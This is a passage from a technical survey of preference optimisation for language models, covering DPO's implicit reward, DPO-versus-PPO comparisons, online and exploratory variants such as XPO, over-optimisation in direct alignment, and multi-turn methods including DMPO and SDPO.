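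With longer responses, the implicit reward can do worse than chance at ranking a paraphrase of the winner above a paraphrase of the loser. The winner's paraphrase passes through contexts similar to the winner's own, where training raised the probability of the winner's next tokens and so lowered the probability of other wordings. In contexts similar to the loser's, training lowered the probability of the loser's tokens, which makes other wordings more likely. The winner's paraphrase can therefore lose reward while the loser's paraphrase gains it.

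Razin and colleagues observed this in models with unfrozen networks. They wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained four small models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time.

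A policy needs only one good phrasing of an answer, whereas a judge has to recognise all of them. Low accuracy on paraphrases of the preferred answer would therefore do little harm to a DPO model that keeps using the original wording. The increased probability of paraphrases of the rejected answer is more worrying, since the model might write them. This increase resembles the likelihood displacement described earlier.

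### DPO against PPO

In the original 2023 experiments, DPO did better than PPO at summarizing Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summary to a human-written one about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. This was a single task with one PPO implementation, and Song and colleagues later found PPO ahead on the same task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Swamy and colleagues spent a long time tuning DPO and got much higher scores for it than earlier papers had. Tuning alone can evidently change results on this benchmark by more than the original four-point gap.

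Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, made a broader comparison. They started from Tülu 2, a fine-tuned model with 13 billion parameters, and gave both methods exactly the same comparisons. DPO trained on them directly, while PPO used a reward model of the same size trained on them. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks, on which the starting model scored 56.8:

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
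|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

Ivison and colleagues found that PPO outscored DPO on all five datasets where they compared the two, but by only 0.7 points on average. The choice of data mattered far more, since DPO's scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across the 14 datasets they tried. PPO led by an average of 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning, but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. Its apparent 2.3-point lead in safety came almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where DPO training removed much of the starting model's safety. On the other four datasets, PPO models were slightly less safe than DPO models on average.

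A better reward model did not reliably widen PPO's lead. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the policy's accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems from 53% to 58%, but its overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8. Another 13-billion-parameter reward model, trained on a wider mix of data, scored 79.8 on a standard test of ranking accuracy, compared with 61.0 for the original, but produced a slightly worse policy. PPO's small lead in the table therefore doesn't seem to require an unusually good reward model. It could come from PPO's fresh samples or from its update rule, since this experiment changes both at once. Ivison and colleagues also found that PPO's performance depended on how the coefficient of the KL penalty was tuned.

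The PPO models were far more likely than the DPO models to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, even without an example to follow. This difference does fit the fresh-samples explanation, because a policy that keeps sampling can produce written reasoning by chance and be rewarded for it, even if few of the recorded pairs contain any.

More recent comparisons do not produce a general winner either. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMA-7B models with PPO, DPO and two other methods from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. On unfamiliar prompts, DPO was among the most factual, DPO and PPO were the safest, and PPO best combined short answers with useful suggestions when refusing harmful requests. A language model did most of the judging. Human annotators agreed with it on safety in 98% of cases but on conciseness in only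 63%, so PPO's advantage in conciseness is less certain. The study compares whole methods, so it does not separate the effects of the reward model, the samples and the tuning.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) controls more carefully for chance. It tested 20 variants of the DPO loss under identical conditions, with 100 training runs and a statistical correction for multiple comparisons, and none beat the original. With 1.5-billion-parameter models, however, SGRPO, a relative of the GRPO algorithm, scored 8.9 points above DPO. Small changes to the loss thus seem to matter less than switching to a method like GRPO, which samples from the current policy and scores the results. The study does not show which part of that switch helped, and the ranking of the algorithms changed with model size.

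### Why the longer route can work better

PPO's advantage over DPO is puzzling because both methods start from the same comparisons. A reward model trained on those comparisons cannot contain more information about the judges than the comparisons do, and the policy's own samples contain none. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, makes this precise.

Swamy and colleagues prove the stronger result that DPO and reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model have the same set of solutions if the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy's log-ratios. Fitting either one to the comparisons then selects the same reward, and reinforcement learning against that reward returns the DPO policy, because the reward is that policy's log-ratio. This holds for any number of comparisons, whichever responses they cover. The proof assumes perfect optimisation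 and a network that can represent the solution.

They then built an experiment close to these assumptions. Offline DPO trained on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. Online DPO sampled 25 summaries of each post from the model, ranked them with an explicit reward model, and used the highest and lowest as the winner and loser. The reward model was trained from the same checkpoint on the same human comparisons, and both methods used the same loss, optimiser and hyperparameters. Online DPO's win rate was still 10 to 12 points higher. Only the training pairs differed, so neither PPO's update rule nor extra tuning can explain the gap. A round of online DPO also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without any new human judgements.

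Song and colleagues attribute the gap to coverage. The DPO loss does not restrain responses that appear in no pair, while RLHF penalises the policy's own samples. Swamy and colleagues agree that coverage contributes but doubt that it is the whole explanation, partly because adding such a penalty to DPO narrowed the gap without closing it. They also point out that both of their runs used the same form of regularisation. That argument is weaker than it looks, because online DPO drew its pairs from the policy that also served as its reference, so those pairs covered that policy's typical responses much better than the human dataset did.

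Another of their experiments supports the view that the source of the responses matters. They replaced the human dataset with pairs sampled from the fine-tuned model and judged by GPT-4o. Offline DPO on these pairs did about as well as online DPO starting from the same fine-tuned model. Results improved only with a further online round that started from the DPO model. When the original pairs already come from the starting model, labelling new pairs with a reward model adds little until training has changed the policy.

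Nearly tripling the number of prompts left the win rate almost unchanged. If fresh responses only made the optimisation easier, the extra ones should have raised it.

Swamy and colleagues favour a different explanation, that judging is easier to learn than generating. They illustrate it with a maze. A few comparisons in which paths that reach the exit beat paths that don't are enough to learn what counts as success. Learning to walk the maze directly from comparisons takes enough examples to determine the right direction in every cell. A reward model can learn the simple rule first, and reinforcement learning can then compute the directions. On this account, training a reward model first helps by adding an assumption that simple rewards are more likely to be right and restricting the search to policies that are optimal for such rewards. It adds no information about the judges. With unlimited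 comparisons the advantage should disappear, because the data would determine every direction.

Swamy and colleagues tested this explanation's predictions. If judging summaries is simple, a small reward model should be enough. In their test, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as a larger one. If judging is no easier than generating, online DPO should lose its advantage. When they asked for two-word summaries, the advantage shrank to at most about one point. It vanished when they scored summaries by word overlap with a reference text, a reward that a model can learn only by learning the reference texts. The two-word test is less convincing because such short summaries leave little room for improvement. With the overlap score, a second pass of offline DPO still brought a small gain, so the models still had room to improve.

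Swamy and colleagues also use this argument to explain why the implicit reward ranks responses less accurately. They say a DPO model has to learn to generate good responses as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues object to this part of the argument, because an implicit reward depends only on how much a response's probability has changed from the reference policy. If a correct solution has a probability of 10<sup>−20</sup> under the reference policy, making it 22,000 times as likely gives it an implicit reward of 1 at β = 0.1. The model can then rank it above an incorrect solution whose probability hasn't changed, but will still almost never write it.

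Razin and colleagues confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but is thought to be very hard to find in general. After training on correct and incorrect routes, a 1-billion-parameter model's implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, slightly better than an explicit reward model, but the model could not produce any correct routes. They conclude that the difficulty of generating correct answers does not explain the implicit reward's lower accuracy elsewhere, though they accept that it may explain why DPO produces worse policies.

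The limits of the network may also explain part of the gap. In the one-weight example described earlier, DPO reduced the average reward, which RLHF with an accurate reward model could not have done. Razin and colleagues also cite a case constructed by Shi and colleagues in which an explicit reward model needs fewer comparisons than an implicit one, but it relies on unusual reward models and a fitting method designed for one particular true reward. Nobody has established how much of the gap between large models is due to the limits of the network.

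These explanations can all be true at once, and the controlled experiments do not show how much of the gap each one accounts for. The experiments do show that offline DPO and RLHF are not interchangeable in practice, even though they share an optimum.

### Renewing the data

With a fixed dataset, DPO trains towards a fixed endpoint. *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether each training step made the finished model's own responses more likely. DPO's steps consistently did, while many PPO steps had almost no effect or made those responses less likely, which Wang and colleagues interpret as exploration. This measure compares a run only with its own endpoint, so it doesn't show whether the finished model is good. They also found that DPO's weight on each pair mainly protected against overfitting.

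Online DPO uses the same loss as DPO, but the policy it trains toward changes during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typical loop. The current policy generates several responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses become a new pair. After a DPO update on these pairs, the updated policy generates the next batch. Iterated DPO (often called iterative DPO) works the same way but collects a large batch of pairs before each of a few rounds of training.

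Like Mistral's online version of DPO, the loop needs a reward model, although it avoids PPO's critic. According to the guide, online DPO also eliminates distribution shift, the mismatch between the training data and the policy's current outputs. That is true of the pairs, but the reward model still has to score responses increasingly unlike its own training data. Replacing the reward model with new human judgements, or with a stronger language model as the judge, adds information about preferences in each round, which Swamy and colleagues' reward model could not do.

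DPO's own implicit reward can also serve as the judge, which avoids training a separate reward model. Lin and colleagues tested both options with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The figures are length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval benchmark:

| Judge of the new pairs | Before DPO | After offline DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 5.9% | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |
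| Implicit reward | 5.9% | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |

The implicit reward improved the policy that defines it, but only by about a quarter as much as the explicit reward model did. Both were trained on the same original comparisons, so the difference here came from the type of reward model, not the freshness of the samples. Both stopped providing useful corrections after about one round.

### Deliberate exploration in XPO

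Sampling from the current policy is a weak way to discover something new. A response with a probability of one in a million will appear about once in a million samples, and no judge can reward it before then. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this can defeat online DPO even when there are only two possible responses. For any β below about 0.087, they construct a reference policy that makes the better response so rare that, with constant probability, every policy falls short of the optimum by at least 1/8 throughout

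$$T\;\le\;\tfrac12\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds of one comparison each. At β = 0.05 this is only about six rounds, but at β = 0.01 it is about 134,000. A small β permits the policy to move far from the reference policy without giving it any reason to try what the reference policy neglects. Offline DPO has the same problem.

Their method, XPO, adds one term to the online DPO loss:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\Big\{\alpha\sum_{i}\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)\;-\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big\}$$

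In the first sum, each ỹ<sub>i</sub> is a response from the reference policy, and α sets the strength of the exploration bonus. Minimising this sum makes the reference policy's typical responses less likely, which leaves more probability for other responses. The second sum is the usual loss on all the pairs collected so far. Each new pair contains one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy.

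The bonus can be interpreted through the value of the prompt, β log Z(x), which for the best policy equals a response's true reward minus its implicit reward. Lowering a response's probability lowers its implicit reward, which raises the implied value for a given true reward. XPO therefore favours policies that imply more reward is available than the data have shown. This is optimism in the face of uncertainty, a standard principle of reinforcement learning. The policy earns more reward if the optimistic guess is right, and the next comparisons correct the guess if it is wrong.

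In the running example with responses A, B and C, the reference policy produces A or B 90% of the time, so the bonus mostly moves probability towards C. Offline DPO can also drift towards C when no preference pair contains it, and if C is bad, no data corrects the error. In online training, the drift leads to comparisons that include C, so judges can reject it.

Xie and colleagues prove that XPO comes close to the best policy after a number of comparisons that does not grow exponentially as β shrinks. The number depends on how well a single, ideally chosen mix of responses could cover everything the candidate policies might write. The proof assumes that the network can represent the best policy, that the optimiser can solve a problem that gets harder as β falls, and that each action determines the next state, as happens when a model writes a single response.

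They tested XPO with three rounds of training on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using a separate preference model as the judge. The first two columns measure chat quality and the third measures grade-school mathematics:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 |
| Iterated DPO, round 1 | 23.3 | 19.2 | 77.8 |
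| Iterated DPO, round 3 | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
| XPO, round 1 | 22.1 | 18.7 | 76.6 |
| XPO, round 3 | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 |

Most of the improvement came from the first round of DPO. XPO's final lead on the chat benchmarks is about two points, and Xie and colleagues warn that repeated runs can differ by three or four. An existing model that used a simpler kind of exploration did as well on one benchmark. It was trained on the best and worst of eight responses instead of on just two responses, and it reached 31.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and 23.1 on Arena-Hard, but this required generating four times as many responses. The experiments so far therefore support XPO much less strongly than the theory does.

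### Over-optimisation without a reward model

In RLHF, over-optimisation eventually makes responses worse while their scores from the reward model continue to rise. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses, each with seven values of β. As the KL divergence from the reference policy grew, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell.

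They fitted the results with a formula from earlier research on RLHF:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

R is quality, measured here by win rate, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. When both are positive, the curve peaks at d = e<sup>a/b−1</sup> and then declines. The formula fitted the data from DPO-like methods about twice as well as a quadratic in the KL divergence, but no better than a quadratic in d. The evidence is therefore stronger for the rise and fall than for the exact formula.

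The decline can begin within a single pass through the data. Among the 6.9-billion-parameter models, runs with a small β often reached their best win rate after the first quarter of the data and then got worse. Overfitting through repeated passes, as in Pipano and colleagues' experiment, therefore cannot be the only cause. The smaller, 1-billion-parameter models got worse almost immediately. IPO declined less than DPO and SLiC, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no decline. This agrees with Azar and colleagues' argument for a fixed target gap.

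Part of the problem is response length. Judges often prefer longer responses, and a model can learn to write longer responses more easily than better ones. Rafailov and colleagues found that length alone explained the largest share of the variation in the implicit reward of new responses in the smallest models and in those with the least freedom to depart from the reference policy. However, adding a length correction to the loss did not remove over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

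Over-optimisation arises somewhat differently in DPO than in RLHF. In RLHF, the reward model misjudges unfamiliar text, and training later moves the policy toward text that is scored too highly. In DPO the implicit reward and the policy are the same network, so an error in the reward for an unseen response is already an error in that response's probability. Rafailov and colleagues attribute over-optimisation mainly to the gaps in coverage described earlier. In a small artificial task with a single preference pair, training with each of the three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

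The usual training statistics can't be used to tell when a DPO model starts to get worse. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between the accuracy of the implicit reward and the policy's win rate. For IPO they found a weak relation, entirely because larger models did better on both measures. Training loss was no better a guide. To find the checkpoint where the decline begins, a developer has to sample responses from the model and have someone judge them.

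## What changes when the interaction has several turns

The derivations so far cover only one response. In a conversation, the user then replies, and the assistant has to continue from text it did not write. Developers can still train on conversations with DPO, but the result depends on what the judges compared and on how predictable the user's replies are.

### Judging replies or whole conversations

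The usual approach, used for Olmo 3's multi-turn pairs, treats everything before the assistant's last message as the prompt and compares two versions of that message. The original DPO paper did this with multi-turn dialogues from Anthropic, as Gao, Zhan and colleagues note in *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024). If the judges consider each reply alone, the loss carries no information about later turns, because it depends only on the history, the two replies and the judges' choice. It would be the same whether the preferred reply led to a working internet connection or an angry customer.

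In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this is why assistants often guess what an ambiguous request means instead of asking. Someone who asks about "football" may mean either of two sports. A complete answer about one sport looks more useful to a judge than a clarifying question, even though it is useless to people who meant the other.

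Training on recorded histories causes another problem, which Gao and colleagues call covariate shift. Some other policy wrote the earlier assistant messages in the dataset, but the trained model writes its own when people use it, so it may have to continue conversations unlike any in its training data.

Judges can instead compare two whole conversations, so that their choice reflects the later effects of an early message. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a seller who opens with a very high price. The opening looks bad on its own but may be part of a good strategy. The drawback is that one choice covers many messages, good and bad.

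A pair of single replies can also carry information about later turns if the judge sees what each reply leads to. For one of their baselines, Lang and colleagues continued the conversation from each reply to the end and compared the results. Such a label depends on the policy that wrote the continuations. A clarifying question will look pointless if that policy ignores the answers, even if a better-trained one would use them. Lang and colleagues note that these labels become biased as the policy changes.

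### Only the assistant's messages enter the log-ratio

Let s<sub>t</sub> be the conversation before the assistant's message number t, a<sub>t</sub> that message, and o<sub>t</sub> the reply to it. The reply can come from a user or from a tool, such as a program that runs the assistant's code. The probability of a whole conversation τ is a product of two kinds of factors:

$$P_\pi(\tau\mid s_1)=\prod_{t}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\;P(o_t\mid s_t,a_t)$$

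The reply probabilities P are usually unknown, but they don't depend on which policy wrote the assistant's messages. Dividing by the same product for the reference policy removes them:

$$\log\frac{P_\pi(\tau\mid s_1)}{P_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(\tau\mid s_1)}=\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

In practice, the training program masks the replies, leaving their tokens out of the sum, but the model still reads them as context for its next message. *DiaTool-DPO* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this for conversations about using software tools, where the user's messages differ between the preferred and rejected versions.

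Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, note that some earlier work treated outside messages as if the model had written them. With customer conversations, this would train the model to give a higher probability to customer messages such as "Thanks, it works now". The model would get better at writing what satisfied customers write, but this wouldn't help it fix a customer's connection.

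### The luck term

Leaving the replies out of the log-ratio does not remove their effect on the result. To see this, take the soft Bellman equation from the token-level derivation and use whole messages as actions. Suppose that the conversation has T assistant messages and receives a single reward R at the end. Before the last message, the assistant does not know which reply will come, so the Q-function of a message is an average over the possible replies:

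$$Q^*(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}_{o_t}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\big]\quad (t<T),\qquad Q^*(s_T,a_T)=R$$

As before, the best policy satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=Q^*(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_t)$$

Adding this up over all T messages and solving for the reward gives the result of Xiong and colleagues:

$$R=\underbrace{V^*(s_1)}_{\text{starting value}}+\underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}}_{\text{implicit reward}}+\underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Big(V^*(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}_{o_t}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\big]\Big)}_{\text{luck}}$$

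Each part of the luck term is the value of the state the conversation reached, minus the value expected before the reply arrived. It is positive when the customer happens to have an easily fixed fault and negative when the customer gives up early. The starting value cancels between two conversations from the same prompt, as before, but the luck terms generally don't, and the standard DPO loss omits them.

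When replies are fully predictable, luck is zero and the loss is exact. Xiong and colleagues rely on this for mathematics problems, where the replies come from a code interpreter and the same code normally gives the same output. They say the loss is biased for conversations with a human or another language model. The size of the bias depends on how much the value varies between possible replies. A customer who can phrase the same answer in ten ways adds almost no luck, because the value is nearly the same for each phrasing.

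This also resolves an apparent contradiction between two papers. *From r to Q* (Rafailov and colleagues) shows that the values of all intermediate states cancel, and suggests that DPO could therefore suit multi-turn tasks. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) says that the partition function cannot cancel over several turns because it depends on the current state.

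Each state has its own partition function, but β times its logarithm is the state's value, which cancels as in the token-level derivation. Shi and colleagues are left with extra terms because they apply the single-response formula at every turn, with the immediate reward where the Q-function should be. The values cancel if each action determines the next state, as Rafailov and colleagues assume, even when conversations differ in length. Shi and colleagues are right that cancellation fails when replies are random, but the cause is the randomness of the replies rather than the separate partition functions.

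### Ask or answer

A constructed example shows how much the missing term can matter. An assistant receives an ambiguous request and can either answer at once or ask a question. Answering always leads to a return (total reward) of 0.6. Asking leads to a return of 10 with probability 0.1 and to 0 otherwise, depending only on the user's reply. The reference policy chooses each option half the time, and β is 1. Asking is better on average, with a mean return of 1.0. The formula above splits each return as follows:

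| Conversation | Return | Starting value | Log-ratio under the best policy | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks, favourable reply | 10 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 9.00 |
| Asks, unfavourable reply | 0 | 0.82 | 0.18 | −1.00 |
| Answers at once | 0.6 | 0.82 | −0.22 | 0 |

Now let judges compare one conversation that asks with one that answers, and choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. If the reply was favourable, the question wins almost every time. If not, it wins 35% of the time, because σ(−0.6) is about 0.35. Overall, the question wins in

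$$0.1\,\sigma(9.4)+0.9\,\sigma(-0.6)\approx 0.42$$

of comparisons. DPO has a single log-ratio for asking, whatever the reply, so the best it can do is match this overall rate. The trained policy asks 42% of the time, less often than before training, whereas the best policy asks 60% of the time. At DPO's usual β of 0.1 the same labels produce a policy that asks only 4% of the time, and the best policy would ask 98% of the time. More data would not help, since 42% is the exact rate.

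The example works because the Bradley-Terry model compresses large differences. A return of 10 is far better than 0.6, but a judge can only prefer it every time, just as they would a return of 100. If returns vary symmetrically around their mean, the option with the higher mean still wins more than half of the comparisons, though possibly only just. A question that led to 6 or −4 with equal probability would also have a mean of 1.0, and it would beat a return of 0.6 in 50.3% of comparisons.

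Rare disasters distort the result in the opposite direction. Suppose a reset usually helps a little, with a return of 1, but one time in ten it wipes the customer's settings, with a return of −20. The reset's mean return is −1.1, which is worse than the return of 0 from doing nothing. But the reset is preferred to doing nothing in 66% of comparisons, so DPO would learn to recommend it.

A reward model trained on the same comparisons can avoid the error, because its input includes the user's reply and it can score the two conversations that begin with asking differently. If its scores are accurate, reinforcement learning samples many conversations in which asking earns 1.0 on average. But if the reward model scored the favourable conversation at 5 instead of 10, asking would appear to earn only 0.5, and reinforcement learning would also favour answering directly. This scoring mistake would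 be hard to detect in the data, because the reward model would predict that the favourable conversation loses to the direct answer about once in 80 comparisons, when it actually loses about once in 12,000.

### Taking luck out of the labels

One repair is to compare averages. From each of the two first messages, a simulator continues the conversation several times, and the judge compares the mean returns:

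| Continuations averaged | Comparisons that the question wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 42% |
| 2 | 47% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 58% |
| Unlimited | 60% |

Three continuations are enough to reverse the preference here, though a rarer or larger success would require more. With unlimited continuations, DPO learns the best policy exactly.

Zhang and colleagues built their labels in a similar way. They took questions for which several annotators had given different correct answers and simulated one user for each answer. If the model asked a clarifying question, each simulated user replied according to the answer they had in mind, and the model then gave its final answer. The clarifying question's score was the share of users who got the answer they expected. Zhang and colleagues scored direct answers the same way, without the extra exchange, and preferred them in ties so that the model would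 not learn to ask needlessly. The score averages over what the user might have meant, which is the unpredictable part of these conversations, but it covers only one further exchange.

Xiong and colleagues propose keeping single conversations and estimating the luck term instead. A separate network would predict the value of each state, and the training program would add the estimated difference in luck to the difference in log-ratios inside the DPO loss. In the example, asking has luck of 9 or −1. Adding either number to the correct log-ratio gap of 0.4 gives the true difference in return, 9.4 or −0.6, so the corrected loss has the right optimum. Xiong and colleagues leave this method for future research and note that it makes DPO much more like ordinary reinforcement learning, since it brings back a value network.

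The judges could also ignore luck themselves. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) contrasts judges who add up the rewards they see with judges who assess the quality of the decisions. The first kind can prefer buying a lottery ticket because that ticket won. For the second kind, Knox and colleagues define the regret of an action as the value of the state minus the Q-value of the action. They derive this definition by removing the effect of chance from each step.

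Regret is the negative of the advantage, which the log-ratio measures under the KL penalty. Judges who compared regret would therefore prefer asking in 60% of comparisons, and DPO would learn the right policy from single conversations. But the judges would need to know that the question succeeds one time in ten, which a single conversation doesn't reveal. Knox and colleagues think people can judge in either way, and that training or the labelling interface can influence which they use. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) examines that possibility for these two models of judgement and a third based on the change in expected return.

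### DMPO

Shi and colleagues' method, direct multi-turn preference optimisation (DMPO), changes the penalty in the RLHF objective. In place of the probabilities of messages, it compares how often each policy visits each combination of state and action. This is the occupancy measure:

$$d^{\pi}(s,a)=c_T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a\mid\pi),\qquad c_T=\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^{T}}$$

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later turns less weight, and the constant c<sub>T</sub> makes the total equal one. The new objective is

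$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}}\big[r(s,a)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(d^{\pi}\,\|\,d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big)$$

It has the same form as the single-response objective, so the same algebra gives

$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s,a)}+\beta\log Z$$

The occupancy measure is one distribution over all states and actions, so Z is now a single constant. It still does not cancel when two conversations differ in length, because the discounted sum of rewards includes a β log Z term for every turn. Shi and colleagues therefore multiply each conversation's sum by c<sub>T</sub>, where T is its length. Each scaled sum then contains β log Z once, so subtracting one from the other removes it.

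The last step replaces the unknown occupancies with policy probabilities. A state contains the whole history, so reaching it requires every earlier message and reply. In the ratio of occupancies the reply probabilities cancel again, which leaves the log-ratios of all messages up to that point. The first message therefore contributes to every term in the sum, and the last message only to the final one. Collecting the contributions of each message gives the DMPO loss for a preferred conversation τ<sub>w</sub> and a rejected one τ<sub>l</sub>:

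$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DMPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(G(\tau_w)-G(\tau_l)\big),\qquad G(\tau)=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

$$w_t=\gamma^{t-1}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T-t+1}}{1-\gamma^{T}}$$

For a conversation with five assistant messages and γ = 0.9, the weights are 1, 0.76, 0.54, 0.34 and 0.16. The weights still decline when γ approaches 1 and discounting disappears, approaching 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. When γ is close to zero, only the first message has much weight. Shi and colleagues see the emphasis on early turns as protection against noise, because a failing conversation often ends in repeated or meaningless messages from which the model can learn little.

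Shi and colleagues concede a gap in the derivation. Its formula for the best occupancy measure assumes that a policy can produce any distribution over states and actions. But each state consists of the previous state, the assistant's action and the reply, so the assistant cannot freely choose how often later states occur. They say that no loss function can rigorously optimise the reinforcement learning objective in changing multi-turn environments, and offer DMPO as a good approximation that is exact in many cases. Their general claim about loss functions is too pessimistic, since DPO on sufficiently averaged comparisons finds the best policy in the ask-or-answer example.

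The more recent *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) has the same gap. It applies DPO's formula for the best policy to whole trajectories of tool use, multiplying each trajectory's reference probability by e<sup>R/β</sup>. In the ask-or-answer example, this would make 99.96% of replies to the question favourable. The assistant can't achieve this because it controls whether to ask but not what the user replies. The formula is exact only when the assistant's actions determine the replies.

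DMPO does not correct for luck either. In the example, the only choice is in the first message, which DMPO gives a weight of 1, so it learns from single comparisons to ask 42% of the time, as DPO does.

Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) raise two other objections in *SDPO*. They argue that DMPO counts the discount twice, once in the occupancy measure and again in the sum of rewards. This is debatable, because the objective maximises the same discounted sum on average. Their second objection, that Shi and colleagues don't justify dividing by length, is stronger. The division assumes that judges compare average reward per turn instead of total reward. With γ close to 1, a success after two messages would then count five times as much as the same success after ten.

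Jung and colleagues found that DMPO's correction for length was incomplete for their data. As γ approaches 1, the weights add up to 3 for a five-message conversation and 1.5 for a two-message one, so the longer conversation can still accumulate a larger implicit reward. In their data, preferred and rejected conversations differ systematically in length. When the user has left out necessary details, the preferred conversation includes questions and averages 4.1 turns, against 2.8 for the rejected one. When no suitable tool exists, the preferred conversation is a one-turn refusal and the rejected one averages 2.3 turns. To correct for these differences, Jung and colleagues divide each conversation's weights by their total.

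### Comparing segments

Ma and colleagues designed segment-level direct preference optimisation (SDPO) to limit the comparison to the messages that mattered. They argue that when whole conversations are compared, training also lowers the probability of good messages in the losing conversation. And if both conversations start from scratch, one may win only because the model's conversation partner behaved differently.

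SDPO applies DPO to simulated social tasks, such as negotiations, in which each speaker has a private goal. It starts from a conversation in which the trained agent scored below 7 out of 10 on its goal. GPT-4o picks a message that was important to the goal and could have been better. The agent then restarts from just before that message and completes the conversation five times. If the best of these scores higher than the original, it becomes the winner and the original becomes the loser. Otherwise, the program discards the case. GPT-4o next selects the part of the winner that contributed most to the improvement, and the program takes a segment of the same length from the loser. The loss is DPO's, with log-ratios summed over the messages in each segment. In the final set of 1,019 pairs, 89% of the segments were three turns long. With one-turn segments, the method is ordinary DPO on a single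 reply.

Restarting from a shared history removes the luck that came before the chosen message but not the luck that comes after, and taking the best of five selects for lucky outcomes. Suppose the model answered at once in the original conversation and earned 0.6, while in all five new ones it asks a question that earns 10 one time in thirty and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.33. About 16% of such batches contain a success, and the question is then recorded as the preferred message. The program discards the other 84% of batches, so no pair records the failures.

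The method also depends on GPT-4o finding the right message. When three of the researchers checked 40 pairs, they judged its choice correct in 27 cases on average, ambiguous in 11 and wrong in 2.

Ma and colleagues describe the SDPO loss as rigorously derived, because segments of equal length contain the constant Z equally often, so it cancels. But the occupancy ratio for each turn includes all earlier messages, which gave DMPO its heavier early weights. The same derivation for SDPO would weight the messages of a three-turn segment 3, 2 and 1, whereas SDPO weights them equally. The soft Bellman equation does give equal weights, but for complete conversations with predictable replies. SDPO is better understood as a practical way of concentrating the loss on a few messages. Equal lengths do seem to matter in practice, since training collapsed when the losing segments were longer than the winning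 ones. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the uncancelled constant. Another possible cause is that a longer losing segment contains more messages whose probability training can lower.

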